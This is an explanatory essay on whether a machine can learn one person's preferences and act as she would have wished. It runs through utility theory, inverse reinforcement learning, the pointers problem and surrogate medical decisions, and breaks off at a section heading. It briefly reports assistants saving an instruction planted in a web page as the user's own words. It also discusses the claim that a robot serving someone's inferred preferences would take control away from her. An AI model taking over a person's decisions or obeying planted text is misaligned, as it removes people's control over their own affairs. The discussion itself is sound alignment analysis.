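# Can a machine be given a person's preferences and act as that person would have wished?

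## What it would mean to give a machine your preferences

Preference transfer means setting up a machine to act on a person's preferences in situations that person has not judged. It is a narrow part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, because it concerns one person and one machine and leaves aside how to combine the wishes of many people. Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, argued that nobody can, with any precision, instantiate even one person's preferences in a machine so that it acts as that person would have preferred. The term "instantiation problem" covers any obstacle to doing this, whether in the machine, the data or the person.

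Suppose Ana rents a flat in a city and is about to spend six weeks on a research ship with no link to shore. She authorises a machine to run her affairs, including her search for a house, while she is away, and gives it her correspondence, her bank records and a page of notes. In the third week a seller offers the machine a house in a town Ana has never considered, and wants an answer within two days. The machine can accept, decline or reply in some other way, and not replying amounts to declining.

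Parts of this arrangement already exist. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes a project in which people helped build agents, run by a large language model (LLM), to represent their own preferences. The plan was for each agent to answer survey questions, so that the researcher could compare its answers with the person's, and then to trade surplus solar power for that person in a simulated local energy system. Ana has handed over more than most people say they would. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 situations in work and everyday life. In written comments, respondents leaned towards letting an AI do much of a task while a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Ana can do none of these from the ship, so the machine has to rely on what it already has from her.

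### Preferences, choices and utility functions

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and compares one thing with another. Ana has a preference if she would give up a short commute to have a garden, but liking gardens is not enough by itself.

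A choice is an action, and it may not match the preferences behind it. Ana's choice of a house depends on what she believes about the roof as well as on what she wants. She can also have preferences where she has no choice to make, such as which prize she wins in a raffle. Some economists define preference through choice, an approach called revealed preference that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. On that definition, Ana's preferences can have no gaps, because she always ends up choosing something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. Ana can choose badly by her own standards, or have no view at all about the house, only under this second definition.

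To transfer Ana's preferences to a machine, it is enough that the machine's behaviour follows her ranking. The machine does not have to want a garden. Philosophers who take preferences to be states of mind generally deny that machines have them, but they can still accept that a machine's behaviour follows a ranking.

Engineers and economists usually write such a ranking as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do. But the house is a gamble, because the cellar might flood, and the order of outcomes isn't enough to choose between gambles. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of 0 and 5. The first looks better because its average is 3 and the second's is 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes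 in the same order, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now looks better.

Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got around this by using gambles to measure preferences. Suppose Ana ranks a cottage near her sister above a small terraced house, and the terraced house above staying in her flat. We can set the flat at 0 and the cottage at 1. To place the terraced house, we offer her a gamble between the cottage and the flat, and raise the chance of the cottage until she finds the gamble exactly as attractive as the terraced house. If that happens when the chance of the cottage is ¾, the terraced house gets ¾, since ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾. The scale is arbitrary, as with degrees of temperature. With the flat at 1 and the cottage at 5, the terraced house would get 4, and Ana's preferences would be the same.

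### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees

The procedure assumes that Ana judges a gamble by its expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 which preferences allow this. Four conditions have to hold:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person ranks one above the other or ranks them equal.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
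- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third prospect.

According to the theorem, a person's preferences over gambles meet these conditions if and only if the person always ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. So if a person's preferences over gambles are consistent in this sense, a machine could store them as one number per outcome.

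Real people's preferences may not fit any utility function. The French economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known counterexample in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one ticket is drawn from 100. A person first chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people take the certain money. The person then chooses between $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, with nothing on all other tickets, and many of the same people choose the $2,500. No utility function fits both answers. In each choice, the last 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so they cancel out. The first answer then requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026)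 cites further evidence from 2019 work by Cettolin and Riedl, in which about half the participants in two experiments made choices that standard models of rational preference rule out. Software can still fit a utility function to such people, but it will get some of their choices wrong however much data it has.

For Ana, the troublesome condition is completeness. She may never have compared a garden by the sea with a ten-minute walk to work. Thinking about it might reveal a ranking she already has, let her settle the matter either way, or leave it unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as different kinds of incompleteness, and a machine cannot tell from the missing answer alone which kind it faces. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to utility functions on this ground, arguing that they neglect the possibility of values with no common measure. Many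 decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, ask only that a person could fill in the missing rankings without contradicting the existing ones. That is reasonable to ask of Ana, but it is little help to the machine, because there may be many consistent ways to fill them in and consistency alone does not identify hers.

The theorem also starts from a fixed, finite list of outcomes. If life in the unknown town is not on the list, it has no number, and none of the four conditions supplies one. An engineer could score the house on its garden, price and distance from the city and add up the scores. But that makes a further assumption about how Ana values houses, which may be false, since she might care much more about the sea in a town where she knows somebody.

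The theorem also takes probabilities as given, but no one can look up the odds that Ana would be happy in the town. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory instead derives both the person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. This requires far more preferences, however, because she must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including some that no action could bring about.

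### Three readings of "as she would have wished"

Even if the machine had very good information about Ana, it would still need a standard for what counts as a correct decision, and the details matter in choosing that standard.

Ana has twice signed for a flat on the day she first saw it, because an agent told her others were waiting, and she regretted it both times. In her notes she wrote that she would rather keep renting than live more than an hour from her sister. The town is two hours from her sister's flat. But after Ana sailed, a letter came with the news that her sister has taken a job at the hospital in that town and will move there in the spring. The machine has also obtained a surveyor's report that the cellar floods.

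Ana's predicted choice is what she would choose if asked at the time, mistakes included. If the machine could ring the ship and read her the seller's message, with its two-day deadline, she would very probably agree to the asking price, so a machine that follows her predicted choice accepts.

Her present preference is what she prefers when she sets the machine up. On the day she sailed, she ranked any house that far from her sister below staying in the flat. She had not considered this town, but her ranking covers it well enough, so a machine that follows it declines the house.

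Ana's informed preference is what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. She would want the house if she knew about the sister's move, but not at that price if she knew about the cellar. So the machine makes a lower offer, on condition that the seller repairs the cellar.

In ordinary English, what Ana "would have wished" could describe any of the three acts. The three readings often agree, as they almost certainly would on renewing her home insurance. Here they differ because Ana acts against her own ranking under pressure, and because the facts behind that ranking have changed since she left. Better data about Ana would not make them agree, since a machine could predict her "yes" perfectly and still do the wrong thing, judged by her present preference.

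Writers on AI alignment often draw related distinctions. Li credits Gabriel (2020) with the point that instructions, preferences, interests and values are different targets for an AI system, and separates revealed preferences, which people show in their choices, from ideal preferences (the same as informed preferences), which they would have if they were rational and informed. Instructions are the crudest target. If Ana's notes said "say yes to any house with a garden under my limit", a machine that took them literally would accept a house on another continent. A machine that followed her revealed preferences would avoid that mistake, but it would copy her bad habits along with her tastes. Her two hasty signatures do not show whether she likes to decide quickly or gives way to estate agents.

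The two sets of terms only partly overlap. Instructions and past choices are evidence a machine might use under any of the three readings. The phrase does not cover interests or values. Sea air might do Ana good whether or not she cares for it, and a machine that bought the house for that reason would be looking after her, which is different from acting as she would have wished.

### The gaps between Ana and the machine

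Whichever reading the machine follows, it has to infer preferences from data such as emails, payments and notes, which don't come with a ranking. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe current systems in which the agent estimates a user's preferences from past interactions, feedback and explicit statements, then uses that estimate to choose each action. Explicit statements are informative, but users make few of them, so designers often rely on inference from behaviour. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence directly. One AI agent received 13 choices that a subject had made between lotteries, and another received instructions written by the same subject. The researchers then counted how many of the subject's later choices each agent predicted. The difference between the agents nearly disappeared as the subjects'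 instructions came to resemble those an AI had written for the same task, which suggests that part of the difficulty is putting a preference into words. The study measured only how well the agents predicted choices, and the later lotteries were much like the earlier ones.

The house is nothing like what Ana has chosen before, so the machine must also apply what it learned from familiar situations to new ones. Ordinary assistants have trouble with this. Many save notes about their users. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined what happens when an assistant applies a saved preference such as "keep it brief" to later questions about health, money or the law. The assistant can leave out a warning the user needed, usually with no sign that anything is missing. (Two of the five models tested also treated a line planted in a web page as the user's own words and saved it every time.) The user did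 want brief answers, but she never said how far that preference should extend and probably never thought about it.

The last step is from the person now to the person later. Ana will be much the same when she returns in three weeks, but a house can commit her for decades. Vinding compares the task to predicting, from the state of your brain today, what you will want for dinner in twenty years, when the menu includes ingredients that nobody has yet invented. The machine could be right about everything Ana wants this year and still choose a house that no longer suits her in ten years.

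There are five positions on how to deal with these gaps, or on whether anyone can. The first is that the machine should learn Ana's utility function, largely from what she does, and act to maximise it. The second, which some writers on medical ethics have proposed for patients who cannot speak, is that it should predict what she would choose and do that. The third is that it should work out what she would want if she were better informed. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that Ana has no complete set of preferences to hand over, since people form many of their preferences only while choosing. The fifth is that Ana should keep the choice, and the machine should treat her preferences as something it does not yet know and must ask about.

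## First view: learn the person's utility function

On the first view, the machine would treat the house like any other outcome. It would estimate the house's utility from what Ana has done and said, and compare that with the utility of staying in the flat.

### Why values might reach further than habits

The argument starts from the premise that choices have causes. Ana turned down a larger flat last year because of something about the flat and something about her, and the same things probably explain many of her other choices. If a few values explain hundreds of her decisions, a machine that has found those values can explain her behaviour compactly. It can also apply them to situations where she has no habit to follow. For example, Ana always looks for flats near a tram stop, but that habit doesn't help the machine choose a flat in a town without trams. If she does this because she hates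 driving, the machine can check whether she would need a car there.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) sets out engineers' practical reasons for preferring to learn a person's utility function rather than imitate her. A machine that knows her goal can do better than she does, which it couldn't do by copying her. A description of the goal is also usually much shorter than a description of what she would do in every situation, and it is more reliable when the surroundings change.

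People make this kind of inference about each other all the time, and often get it right. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is highly confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He has never met the cousin or observed their behaviour, but he can safely assume that they value things such as their health. This is an easy case because almost nobody wants a scorpion in the bedroom, while people differ much more about whether they would like to live by the sea. Still, it shows that a preference can be inferred from a person's other values without any record of their behaviour.

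### From noisy choices to a utility

The machine first has to get utilities out of choices, and people don't choose the same thing every time. Suppose that Ana rents somewhere for a week each summer and many of her short breaks, and that the decision usually comes down to a country cottage (A) or a city apartment (B). She picks the cottage 80% of the time. A standard model of such choices is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

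Here uA and uB are Ana's utilities for the two options, exp is the exponential function, and b measures how closely her choices follow her utilities. If b is zero, she is equally likely to choose either option. If b is large, she nearly always chooses the one with the higher utility. In between, she sometimes chooses the one with the lower utility, more often when the two utilities are close. Researchers call a person who fits this model noisily rational.

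Under the model, the odds of A against B equal exp(b(uA − uB)). Ana's odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, so b(uA − uB) = ln 4, which is about 1.39. Her choices determine only this product, so they fit b = 1 with a utility difference of 1.39 and also b = 2 with a difference of about 0.69. This ambiguity is harmless because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, and engineers often set b to 1.

With b fixed, the model can predict choices Ana has never made. Suppose she also picks the apartment over a hotel 80% of the time. The apartment is then 1.39 above the hotel in utility, and the cottage is 2.77 above it. If she had to choose between the cottage and the hotel, the odds would be 16 to 1 for the cottage, so we would expect her to choose it about 94% of the time. This prediction might be wrong, but a list of her past bookings would not have supplied one.

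### Inverse reinforcement learning

Most of what Ana does only makes sense as part of a longer plan. Suppose she spent her evenings for a year on a course she paid for herself, and then moved to a better job. A machine that analyzed each evening separately would infer that she enjoys being in class, rather than that she wanted a better job.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the main method for dealing with plans. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for each action and learns the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

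The researcher describes the person's situation as a set of states, the actions open to her in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. The person's policy is the action she takes in each state. A candidate reward function assigns a number to every combination of state and action, and the value of a course of action is the total reward expected from then on. A reward function with a small negative reward for each evening in class and a large positive reward for the new job explains what Ana did all year.

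Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so the method needs a way to choose among them. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's history of the field, Ng and Russell (2000) and Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote the first IRL papers and looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This approach suits somebody who acts perfectly. Later work allowed for mistakes, and since 2008 most researchers have followed Ziebart and colleagues, who assumed that people choose a course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. This is the noisy-choice formula again, applied to whole sequences of actions.

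Some of the remaining ambiguity is only the choice of zero and unit for the utility scale, and some goes away with more observation. If Ana's office is next to her favourite park, we can't tell from her choice of flat which of the two she wants to be near, but we can if she chooses again after the office moves.

### The same choices, the opposite utility

Another ambiguity remains however many holidays Ana books, because opposite preferences can fit the same choices if b also changes sign. With b = 1 and uA − uB = 1.39, the formula gives an 80% chance that she chooses the cottage. With b = −1 and uA − uB = −1.39, the minus signs cancel and the chance is still 80%, but now Ana prefers the apartment and tends to choose against her own preference. A machine that maximised the first utility function would always book the cottage, and one that maximised the second would always book the apartment.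 Adding the hotel wouldn't show which version is right, since reversing the sign of b and of every utility leaves every probability unchanged.

People systematically act against their preferences in particular circumstances, so negative values of b are hard to rule out, even though nobody seriously thinks that Ana books cottages because she dislikes them. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a post about what makes human preferences hard to infer, mentions procrastinators, people who are prejudiced and don't want to be, and addicts who would never have chosen addiction beforehand. Random noise around a true preference describes none of them well. Ana herself signs too quickly when an agent says that others are waiting. If b can be negative in some situations, the machine has to know which ones, and her choices alone don't contain that information.

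Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house and has to call or fold against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money, has worked out the odds, and expects to win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, thinks his confidence means he has a better hand, and wants to flatter him by letting him win big. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are opposites in this hand.

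Armstrong and Mindermann then generalise the difficulty by splitting a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The machine observes only the resulting policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. So every reward function is compatible with everything Ana does. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they add that, whatever the machine then does on her behalf, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

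Surprisingly, we can't get around this result by preferring simple explanations to complicated ones, though that usually works when scientists choose among curves that pass through the same points. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Imagine a long program that reproduces everything Ana would do. Adding a few characters turns it into a complete theory of her as a person who wants nothing and merely behaves this way. Adding a few different characters describes a person who wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she does, and a few others describe someone who wants the reverse of everything she does and fails every time. Any theory of Ana has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these three.

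The same trick works on a theory that gets Ana's values and weaknesses right. Reversing both the planner and all the values leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer. So a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a reasonable account of what Ana wants from its exact opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language, and the proof needs a language in which operations such as reversing a reward function are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible theory is more complicated than the three silly ones, in which case simplicity would favour the silly ones. They believe this mainly because a sensible theory needs so much detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.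 A full theory of a person would have to state the size of every such bias. The result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. It would also hold with unlimited data, because the proof supposes that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation.

### Adding assumptions about rationality

Yet people judge each other's wants every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to assumptions that humans share about what people are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions and say that humans did not get them from observation alone. In *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, Armstrong argues that a machine needs this human theory of mind too, and that somebody will have to build it in deliberately, because people use theirs by instinct and find it very hard to spell out.

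IRL researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational everywhere, which amounts to keeping b positive. This gives the right answer about the cottage and the apartment. But when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly, the machine takes it for a preference. It would interpret Ana's two hasty signatures as a taste for quick decisions. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann review, instead built particular biases into the model, such as giving too little weight to later rewards, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. A model that allowed for pressure from estate agents could attribute Ana's haste to that pressure.

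Ana's statement that she regrets both flats is not enough to justify that model. Making the statement is also something she does, and the machine has to assume that her later words are a better guide to her preferences than her earlier signature. *Learning (meta-)preferences* raises the same objection to assistance games, in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences it is uncertain about. If the designer assumes that the person knows her own reward function and acts on it, the machine could reasonably take either her words or her deeds as showing her true preferences.

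The reply does answer the theorem's objection to IRL, since the theorem applies only to a machine without such assumptions. But part of what the machine treats as Ana's preferences now comes from whoever wrote the assumptions. If the assumptions are wrong, the machine may still predict her behavior perfectly, in which case checking its predictions would not reveal the error.

A machine that assumes Ana makes mistakes also has a reason to keep decisions away from her, because it does better by the utility function it has inferred whenever it prevents her from choosing badly. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a robot that served human preferences best "would take control away from an irrational human." They note that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination. If Ana cares about running her own life, the reward function has to include that along with her other preferences.

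### Outside the range of past choices

Even if the engineers get these assumptions right and the machine infers Ana's preferences from her choices without error, it can infer them only for the kinds of options she has faced. Living in the new town would mean a two-hour journey to work each way. The machine can use the jobs she has accepted and refused to estimate how much she minds commuting, but none of them was more than an hour away, so they don't show how much she would mind a two-hour journey.

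One utility function that fits Ana's record is pay, in thousands of euros a year, minus 0.2 for each minute of the journey to work. A second is the same up to 60 minutes but subtracts 0.5 for each minute beyond that. Both give the same value to every job Ana has considered, because none was more than 60 minutes away. They therefore predict the same choices and, if she is noisily rational, the same probability of each choice.

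The two functions disagree when Ana chooses between a job that pays 40 and is 20 minutes away and one that pays 65 and is two hours away. Both give the near job 40 − 4 = 36. The first function gives the distant job 65 − 24 = 41, so Ana should take it. The second gives it 65 − 12 − 30 = 23, so she should refuse it.

A single well-chosen observation would distinguish these two functions, which isn't true of the reversed utilities, but Ana is at sea and the seller wants an answer in two days. A preference for simplicity favours the first function because it is a straight line, but that doesn't show that Ana's dislike of commuting increases at a constant rate. Many people can put up with an hour's commute but not a two-hour one.

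De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. A person can reveal her attitude to only a small part of what she cares about, and a machine may match her perfectly on that part and be wrong about the rest. He grants that statistics about other people sometimes fill the gap, as when Spotify recommends a band that a listener has never heard. The machine could likewise learn how commuters in general feel about the second hour. He doubts that this will work for decisions that depend heavily on personal circumstances, or for unprecedented events, where there are no other people to learn from. The problem also grows with what the machine can do, because a machine that can buy Ana a house needs to know much more about her preferences than software that picks her next song.

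### When the person's concepts don't fit the machine's model

So far, Ana's preferences and the machine's data have been in the same terms, such as pay and minutes. Many of the things she cares about are harder to match to its data. In her notes she asks for "a friendly street". The machine has noise readings, crime figures and records of how often tenants move out, and it isn't clear which combination of these, if any, is what she means.

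In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that this difficulty affects human values in general. People care about things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. These things are variables in a person's own model of the world. Ana wants her sister to be happy, not just to seem happy in letters, so the machine can't just aim to make Ana believe that all is well. But it also can't find out whether her sister is happy until it knows what in the world Ana's idea of happiness refers to. Sometimes a person's idea refers to nothing in the world. A person may care about the happiness of ghosts, for example, and a machine that doesn't find any ghosts has no obvious way to act on that.

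Wentworth describes how a machine could go wrong by learning a person's preferences from how she ranks pictures of possible worlds. She ranks a world with mass killings in a distant country low only if she happens to see the graves in a news picture, so the machine learns that she wants the killings kept out of the news rather than prevented. Asking her to rank the machine's actions instead helps only if she can foresee their effects. She may not even have the concepts to understand some of those actions, just as a medieval farmer would not have had the concepts to understand genetic engineering.

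This doesn't depend on human irrationality either. Wentworth imagines a perfect reasoner who always maximises expected utility, and even her behaviour doesn't reveal most of her utility function. She may care about people she can never affect, for instance, and none of her choices can show how much. A machine that reasons with the person's model of the world inherits her errors, but a better model may not contain the things she cares about. Wentworth thinks there is hope in some cases. Trees, for example, form a recurring pattern, so studying one teaches you about others, and even an alien with a very different picture of the world could discover the pattern and match it to our word.

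A machine can have the same problem when it improves its own model. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. He imagines a machine that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. Its engineers then replace its physics with quantum mechanics, where atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, so the goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

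De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and then applying the old utility function. He looks for the translation that makes the two models as nearly interchangeable as possible. If the machine translates a state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get about the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict the same observations.

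He tried this on a machine whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. Its model of the corridor had four positions, and was then replaced by a corrected model with five. In the best of ten computer runs, the right-hand end of the new corridor translated into the right-hand end of the old one, so the machine could still pursue its goal. The new middle position translated into each of the old corridor's two middle positions with a probability of about one half.

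This works well for the ends of the corridor, which look different from everywhere else. If the goal had been the second position from the left, though, the same translation would give the new middle position a utility of about 0.5, only because it half resembles the old goal. The designer might or might not have wanted that. De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It applies only to simple models with a fixed set of actions and observations, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones, so it is far from being able to handle a goal like Ana's friendly street.

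### Building a utility function from partial preferences

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda that tries to address the problem his own theorem raised. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the right assumptions and the machine does most of the inferring.

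The first step is to look for preferences inside the person's thinking. Armstrong calls a comparison that a person makes within her mental picture of a situation a partial preference. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives examples such as "this painting is better than that one" and "I don't like getting punched". Armstrong's theorem is about what follows from behaviour alone, so it doesn't apply to these comparisons, which are facts about how the person thinks. Counting them as her preferences is still a normative assumption, but the designer makes it openly.

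The machine collects partial preferences by asking brief hypothetical questions, or by estimating what the answers would be. The questions have to be short because a long one might lead the person to a preference she didn't have before, though even short ones can set off a chain of reasoning. One example is whether ten firefighters should go into the burning Notre-Dame cathedral to save a relic if there is a 10% chance that all of them will die. An answer mixes several preferences, which the machine would have to separate.

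The machine then weights each partial preference by its strength. It groups similar preferences, extends them to cases the person never considered, and combines them into one utility function that fits the weighted comparisons as well as possible. Before reaching the final result, it takes account of her meta-preferences, her preferences about what her preferences should be. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, by a sympathetic critic, summarises the process as sorting the preferences by level, starting at the top, and letting the result at each level alter the procedure for the next.

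Suppose Ana's wish to sign at once when others are waiting has a weight of 4, and her wish to have a survey done first has a weight of 3. With these weights, she signs. But she has a meta-preference, with a weight of 2, that pressure from agents should not sway her. If the machine subtracts this from the preference she disapproves of, her wish to sign at once falls to 2, and her wish for a survey outweighs it, 3 to 2. The machine has corrected a bias by Ana's own standards without a general theory of human error.

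*Full toy model for preference learning* works through an example in which the procedure gives some strange results. A robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins and has muddled preferences about where they should go. It has no preference between a blue egg on the conveyor belt and a blue egg anywhere else, and the procedure fills this gap by setting the average scores of the two groups equal. As a result, an egg on part of the belt scores higher than an egg on the floor, although the robot's only view about the belt is that moving along it is bad. The robot also has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, which later removes its preferences about objects on the belt.

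Purple cubes and eggs then start to arrive. The robot could ignore them, treat each according to how closely it resembles the objects it knows, or use two spare bins for things in between. Its choice depends on the learning algorithm, a default set by the designer, or the robot's meta-preferences. An engineer extending Ana's preferences to the unknown town would have the same options, but Ana's meta-preferences may not cover this case.

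People can also have preferences about their meta-preferences. Most people would like their choices not to depend on options they reject. *Learning (meta-)preferences* retells the story of the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard there was also cherry. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks the same rule, since she would have taken a smaller one if the largest had not been on the plate. She would want to keep this habit, so the machine needs a third level of preference to protect it. In that post, higher levels completely overrule lower ones, while the robot example weighs them against each other. If Ana's dislike of pressure had a weight of only 0.5, she would still sign, by 3.5 to 3, if the levels were weighed, but would wait for the survey if the higher level overruled the lower. Somebody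 has to choose between these rules, and it may not be clear which one Ana would want.

In the discussion that followed the agenda, a reader raised a more basic objection. The reader values conscious beings having good experiences, but has no idea how to extend this to every possible universe, because nobody knows how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. That is an unsolved problem in philosophy, and the agenda seemed to rely on standard machine learning to solve it. A defender of the agenda agreed that machine learning was not up to the task yet, but said the difficulty came earlier, in working out what the person's concepts refer to, which is the pointers problem again. The synthesis offers a way round the theorem about behaviour, but it cannot start until someone has worked out what "conscious", or "friendly street", refers to.

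### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx proposes a different way to predict what a person would want in cases they have never faced. On his account, the value of most things depends on what they lead to. Miriam, for example, wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. If you know that she wants to avoid the flu and believes the vaccine helps, you can infer that she wants the vaccine before she does anything to get it. Conversely, if you see her get the injection, you can infer that she wants to stay well.

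He thinks the standard approach hides this. A utility function can record how much Miriam values being vaccinated and how much she values being free of flu, but not that she values one because of the other. An IRL program that saw her at the clinic might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the related complaint that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values.

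De Font-Reaulx's proposal is to store the connections. The value of an outcome o is what it is worth in itself, r(o), plus the difference it makes to each other outcome that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over those other outcomes x

The impact of o on x is the expected value of x's happening or not if o occurs, minus the same expected value if o does not occur. After some rearranging, this comes to

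Impact(o, x) = (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x if o) − P(x if not o))

The impact is how much x matters multiplied by how much o changes its probability. Suppose avoiding the flu is worth 10 to Miriam and catching it is worth 0. If the vaccine raises her chance of avoiding it from 85% to 95%, being vaccinated is worth 10 × 0.10 = 1. If she is already immune, being vaccinated is worth 0 because it doesn't change her chance of avoiding the flu.

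This could settle the question of the two-hour commute. Suppose the machine knows that Ana loves her choir, which rehearses at seven on weekday evenings. A one-hour commute would get her home in time, but a second hour would make her late. The machine then has a reason to use the utility function with the steeper penalty, even though Ana never turned down a distant job.

The method still has to start from some of Ana's values, which the machine must infer from what she does or says, with all the assumptions about rationality that this requires. It also works best if a few basic values support many others. De Font-Reaulx argues that they do, citing neuroscience research which suggests that the brain computes expected values in a common currency. But beyond that research he offers only examples such as Miriam's, and he doesn't test the formula on anyone's actual choices. If many of Ana's values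 are basic, such as a fondness for the sea that serves no further purpose, the machine will have to learn each of them separately.

The formula also uses the person's own probabilities, which may be out of date. Suppose seeing her sister every week is worth 10 to Ana and not doing so is worth 0. On the day she sails, she believes that moving to the town would cut her chance of weekly visits from 80% to 10%, so the move is worth 10 × (0.1 − 0.8) = −7 on this count. The machine, which has read the letter about the hospital job, puts the chance at 90% if Ana moves and 10% if she stays, which makes the move worth +8. De Font-Reaulx similarly asks whether a machine should help a man to smoke if he smokes only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health, but leaves the question open. If the machine uses its own probabilities for Ana, it is moving from what she wants now to what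 she would want if she were better informed, which is the third view.

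## Second view: predict the choice, as proposed for patients who cannot speak

On the second view, the machine only has to give the answer Ana would give if the seller's message could reach her on the ship. It doesn't need information about what she values or why. It makes no difference whether she wants a garden for the quiet or for the vegetables if she would say yes either way.

Predicting the choice avoids the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it doesn't require separating what a person wants from the mistakes she makes. A machine that only predicts Ana's holiday bookings can use either of the two opposite utility functions that fit them. Its predictions also give no reason to take decisions away from her, because it never classifies her choices as mistakes. Her utility function can't be observed, but in ordinary life anyone can check the machine's predictions by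 waiting to see what she does.

But unfamiliar options are as hard as before. A predictor trained on the jobs Ana has considered, all within an hour of her flat, would have little evidence about whether she would accept one two hours away.

The fullest arguments for this view come from medical ethics. A doctor with an unconscious patient can't wait for an answer, and doing nothing is also a decision.

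### Substituted judgment

Many patients lose the capacity to make medical decisions without leaving instructions that cover their situation. Doctors usually turn to a surrogate, such as a husband or daughter. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should decide as the patient would have. If a man in a coma needs dialysis, his daughter has to work out whether he would have agreed, even if she would refuse it for herself. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that medicine often can't settle such a question. One option may offer a longer life and another a better one, and people weigh these differently.

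Surrogates are not very good at predicting what patients would choose. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their earlier review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). It covered 16 studies in which researchers put hypothetical cases to patients and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. In one case, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, can't breathe without a machine and is unlikely to wake, and the question is whether they would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. Across 151 cases and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question.

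Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would appoint, and discussing the patient's wishes did not improve the predictions. Several studies found that physicians were even less accurate than surrogates. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates are less accurate in real cases than in these tests, because they have to take in complicated medical facts while frightened and grieving.

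### Predicting from similar patients

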